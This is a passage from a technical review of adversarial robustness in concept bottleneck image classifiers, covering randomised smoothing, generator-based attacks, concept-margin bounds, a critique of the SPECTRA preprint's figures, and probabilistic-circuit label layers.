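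A changed label isn't always a mistake in this experiment. If the generator gives a crow a red wing, "crow" may no longer be the right answer. Latent noise can change the bird too. At size 0.8, it reversed an average of 4.1 of the 15 concepts, as measured by classifiers applied to the generator's concept layer. A network that kept its label through all of these changes might not be using the bird's features to classify it.

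On RIVAL-10, latent noise changed almost none of either classifier's labels. Reversing ten of the 18 concepts changed 6.2% of the standard network's labels and 6.1% of the CBM's. Zhang and colleagues made the task harder by adding classes that resembled the original ten. With ten added, latent noise of size 0.3 changed 8.0% of the standard network's labels and 6.1% of the CBM's. They conclude that concept bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar.

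Their results with another encoder contradict this. With DenseNet-161 on the same task, the same noise changed 6.7% of the standard network's labels and 10.0% of the CBM's. CUB also contains many similar species, and the CBM had no advantage there. Changing the number of concepts didn't produce a clear pattern either. With ten reversed concepts, the CBM was 0.1 points more stable than the standard network when the list had 27 concepts, and 0.5 points less stable when it had 36.

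### Randomised smoothing

Random changes can miss the most damaging one, so Zhang and colleagues also used randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into one with a statistical guarantee. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, labels each copy, and returns the most common label. A small deliberate change shifts the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority.

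For noise that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, suppose the winning label has a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up has $p_B$. If an attacker moves the input by $r$, the winner keeps at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$ and any rival gets at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The winner stays ahead as long as

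$$r<\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a certified radius of about 0.128. Zhang and colleagues estimated the vote shares from 1,000 noisy copies and allowed for sampling error, so each guarantee holds with 95% confidence. If the vote was too close, the classifier abstained, which they counted as an error. They applied the noise to the latent code, so the guarantee covers changes to the generator's input but not arbitrary changes to pixels.

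| Latent noise $\sigma$ on CUB | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, CBM | Radius, standard | Radius, CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 0.0228 | 0.0215 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 0.0747 | 0.0672 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.1034 | 0.0918 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 57.1% | 0.1263 | 0.1183 |

The standard network had a larger certified radius at every noise level and higher accuracy at all but the lowest. The radii grew with the noise partly because the average radius includes only images that the smoothed classifier still labels correctly. On RIVAL-10, nearly all votes agreed for both classifiers, so their radii were almost identical.

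The same idea works for concepts if the noise reverses each one with probability $\rho$. Suppose $\rho=0.1$ and the winning label has a share $p$ above 0.9. In the worst case for the classifier, the label wins every vote in which a certain concept keeps its value, and $p-0.9$ of the remaining 0.1. If an attacker reverses that concept, its original value appears in only 10% of the noisy copies, and the label's share falls to

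$$0.1+0.9\cdot\frac{p-0.9}{0.1}$$

This exceeds one half only if $p$ is above 94.4%. Such a majority is rare on CUB because reversing a single concept changes more than 40% of labels, and the noise reverses at least one of the 15 concepts in 79% of the copies. The average certified radius was 0.002 concepts for the standard network and 0.001 for the CBM, so almost no picture had a guarantee against even one reversed concept. On RIVAL-10, the average radius was about 1.8 concepts for both networks.

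Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests on PixPNet, the prototype network with smaller receptive fields. Its predicted label changed more often than a standard ResNet's in all four settings, by 2.6 to 4.8 percentage points. For example, reversing each concept with a probability of 0.2 changed 54.3% of the ResNet's labels and 57.4% of PixPNet's. They used a separate set of pictures for this comparison, so we can't use these figures to rank PixPNet against the CBM.

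### A deliberate search through the generator

Zhang and colleagues used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, to search for the most damaging change to the latent code or to the generator's concept layer. The table shows how many generated CUB pictures kept their labels.

| Attack and budget | Standard | CBM | Standard, smoothed | CBM, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code, 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
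| Latent code, 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
| Concept layer, 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| Concept layer, 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The CBM kept more of its predicted labels than the standard network when the attack changed the latent code, but fewer when it changed the concept layer. Smoothing helped both classifiers under attack, but under concept noise it lowered their accuracy before any attack to 88.5% for the standard network and 82.5% for the CBM. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence of a trade-off, in which the bottleneck suppresses irrelevant variation but also opens a new route for attacks.

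The difference of 15.5 points at a latent budget of 0.03 is the best evidence in the study that a bottleneck can protect labels. Under random latent noise, however, the CBM was slightly less stable. Both results could be true, since a classifier can be less stable on average and still be harder to fool with the worst perturbation. But the CBM's gradients may again just be less useful to the attack, and Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test rather than a head-to-head comparison.

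The evidence that a concept bottleneck gives attackers a new route is weaker. The attack changes the concepts that the generator uses to produce the bird image, and both classifiers receive only the finished image. The attacker never directly changes the CBM's own concept scores, so the experiment doesn't test whether access to those scores creates a weakness. It also doesn't explain Rasheed and colleagues' results on pixel noise, because it includes no pixel attacks, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge their tests can't replace.

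### How far the scores must move

For a CBM with a linear label layer, we can calculate exactly how large a change to the concept scores must be to change the label. Let $w_y$ and $b_y$ be the weights and constant term for the predicted species $y$, and $w_t$ and $b_t$ those for a rival $t$. With concept scores $c$, the predicted species leads by

$$m_t=(w_y-w_t)\cdot c+b_y-b_t$$

A change $\delta$ to the scores adds $(w_y-w_t)\cdot\delta$ to this lead. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of that term is at most $\lVert w_y-w_t\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$. To remove the lead, the attacker therefore needs

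$$\lVert\delta\rVert\ge\frac{m_t}{\lVert w_y-w_t\rVert}$$

The most efficient change is in the direction $w_t-w_y$ and reaches this limit exactly, unless it would push a score outside its allowed range. The competing label with the smallest ratio is the easiest target.

In the earlier example with two concepts, the first species led by $2c_1+2c_2-1.6$, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gave a lead of 0.4. The weight difference is $(2,2)$, with a length of about 2.83, so the smallest change that removes the lead has size about 0.14 and lowers each score by 0.1. With more concepts, the change to each score can be even smaller. A change of size 0.46 spread evenly over 312 concepts moves each score by only 0.026, which a reader would hardly notice.

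An attacker who controls only the image must find pixels that shift the predicted concepts enough to change the label. As with prototype classifiers that use an encoder, a wide margin in concept space protects the label only if the concept predictor doesn't turn small changes in the image into large changes in the concepts.

### SPECTRA and an impossible distance

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, a preprint by an independent researcher, uses this formula to design a defence called SPECTRA. During training, it adds the term

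$$-\lambda_s\log\big(1+\lVert\delta_{\min}\rVert^2\big)$$

to the usual concept and label errors. Here $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest concept change that would alter the label, and $\lambda_s$ sets how strongly training rewards a larger distance. The model had a ResNet-18 encoder, 312 concept scores between 0 and 1, and a linear label layer for 15 CUB species.

According to the preprint's abstract, SPECTRA raised the smallest successful perturbation from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline. The detailed results don't support the claim that it did both at once.

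| $\lambda_s$ | Accuracy | "Relative" perturbation norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236.07 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

The model with a norm above 4,200 was 10.6 points less accurate than the baseline. The model with a norm of 14.30, the setting Sridhar recommends, lost about 2 points.

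A feasible change to these concept scores cannot have a norm of 4,249. Each list of scores has 312 numbers between 0 and 1, so two lists are furthest apart when every number differs by 1, which makes their distance $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7. If the smallest change that alters the label were larger than this, no possible list of scores could change the label. The model would then give every bird the same label, and could hardly reach 61.6% accuracy on 15 species.

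Even a distance of 14.30 is hard to believe, because two lists of yes-or-no values are that far apart only if they differ on about 204 of the 312 concepts. If the model correctly labels two species whose lists are closer together, the boundary between them must be closer too. The 15 species include at least three albatrosses, which probably share most of their attributes.

Sridhar doesn't define what makes the norm "relative", so the numbers may measure something else. The training term could also inflate them artificially. If the weights of two species become almost identical while their constant terms differ, the formula divides a normal lead by nearly zero. A lead of 5 and a weight difference of 0.001 would give a distance of 5,000. The label layer would then separate those two species by their constant terms and hardly use the concepts. The training term has no upper limit, so training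 can always increase it by bringing the weights closer together.

The claim that a larger concept margin provably requires a larger pixel perturbation also fails. Suppose a perturbation of size 1 can move one concept by 0.1 and another by 1. Moving the first concept by 0.5 then takes a perturbation of size 5, while moving the second by 1 takes only size 1. The preprint shows two attacked photographs on which SPECTRA kept its label, but it doesn't report accuracy under a pixel attack for a whole test set, so it provides little evidence that SPECTRA makes labels harder to change.

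### Replacing the linear label layer

Chen and Zhao studied a CBM with a different label stage, the neural probabilistic circuit (NPC). Its recognition model gives probabilities for attributes such as colour and shape. A probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that stores how attributes and labels occur together, then supplies the probability of each label for each combination of attributes. The NPC averages over all combinations $a$:

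$$P(y|x)=\sum_a P(a|x)\,P(y|a)$$

An attack on the image changes $P(a|x)$ but leaves $P(y|a)$ alone. Chen and Zhao measure the change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For an attacked image $x'$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\frac12\sum_y\Big|\sum_a\big(P(a|x)-P(a|x')\big)P(y|a)\Big|\le\frac12\sum_a\big|P(a|x)-P(a|x')\big|$$

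because the values of $P(y|a)$ add up to 1 for each combination. If the attributes are also independent of each other given the image, the right side is at most the sum of the changes for the individual attributes. Suppose an attack moves each of three attributes by at most 0.1. No label's probability can then change by more than 0.3, so a label that starts at 0.9 still wins.

A linear label layer has no such limit. In the earlier leakage example, a difference of 0.08 in one score changed a species' lead by 8 points because the weight was 100. In an NPC, shifting one attribute's probability by 0.08 can't change any label's probability by more than 0.08, though that can still reverse a close decision.

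Chen and Zhao's theorem sets an upper limit on the damage, but the circuit can still affect how much occurs. A circuit that gave every combination the same label, for example, would be perfectly stable however badly the recognition model failed. The theorem is therefore weaker than their conclusion that an NPC's robustness depends only on its recognition model. The proof also holds for any table of label probabilities, so it doesn't depend on using a circuit.

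Their improved version, RNPC, tolerates some wrong attributes. For each class, it groups the usual attribute combinations with all others that differ from them in at most $r$ attributes. If combinations from different classes always differ in at least $d$ attributes, the largest $r$ that keeps these groups separate is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{d-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Suppose a no-entry sign is red and round with a slash, and every other class differs from it in at least three attributes. If an attack makes the sign look blue to the model, RNPC still counts it towards "no entry", in the same way that an error-correcting code repairs a damaged message.

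### Measuring the benefit

Chen and Zhao compared both circuits with an ordinary CBM and a model that applies learned logical rules to its concepts. One task was to add five handwritten digits, and each digit was an attribute. They used only ten of the 100,000 possible combinations, chosen so that any two from different classes differed in all five digits, which gave $r=2$. All four models classified more than 99% of the clean images correctly.

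The next attack used 50 steps of PGD on one digit at a time. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.11, or about 28 brightness steps, RNPC's accuracy stayed above 80%, while the NPC's fell below 40%. The other two models did worse than the NPC. With two digits under attack, RNPC's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than that of the best other model. Its advantage tended to shrink when more than $r$ digits were attacked.

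The comparison between RNPC and the NPC is convincing because they share the same trained parts and differ only in how they combine them. The comparison with the ordinary CBM is less clear because both circuit models used a separate small network for each attribute, while the CBM used one network for all its concepts. An attack on one digit could therefore disturb the CBM's other concepts more easily, regardless of its label layer. PGD targeted attributes rather than labels, so an attack aimed directly at the label might do more damage to any of the models.

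RNPC's protection depends on redundancy that real datasets may lack. The full German traffic sign dataset has classes that differ in only one attribute, which makes $r=0$. Chen and Zhao selected and merged classes to raise $r$ to 1, but the advantage of both circuit models still shrank as the attack budget grew, because an attack on one attribute also made the recognition model mispredict other attributes. Every diamond-shaped sign in this dataset is white, so the model may partly infer colour from shape. Adversarial training of the recognition model reduced this effect and improved both circuit models.

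The NPC also has to cover every combination of attributes, which would be impossible with CUB's usual 112 concepts. RNPC needs only the common combinations for its label stage, but it still needs enough distance between the classes. Chen and Zhao suggest increasing that distance by adding new attributes or repeating existing ones. New attributes could help if an attacker has to attack each one separately. Repeating an attribute increases the distance without making the label harder to change, because a perturbation that makes the recognition model misclassify the attribute makes every copy wrong.
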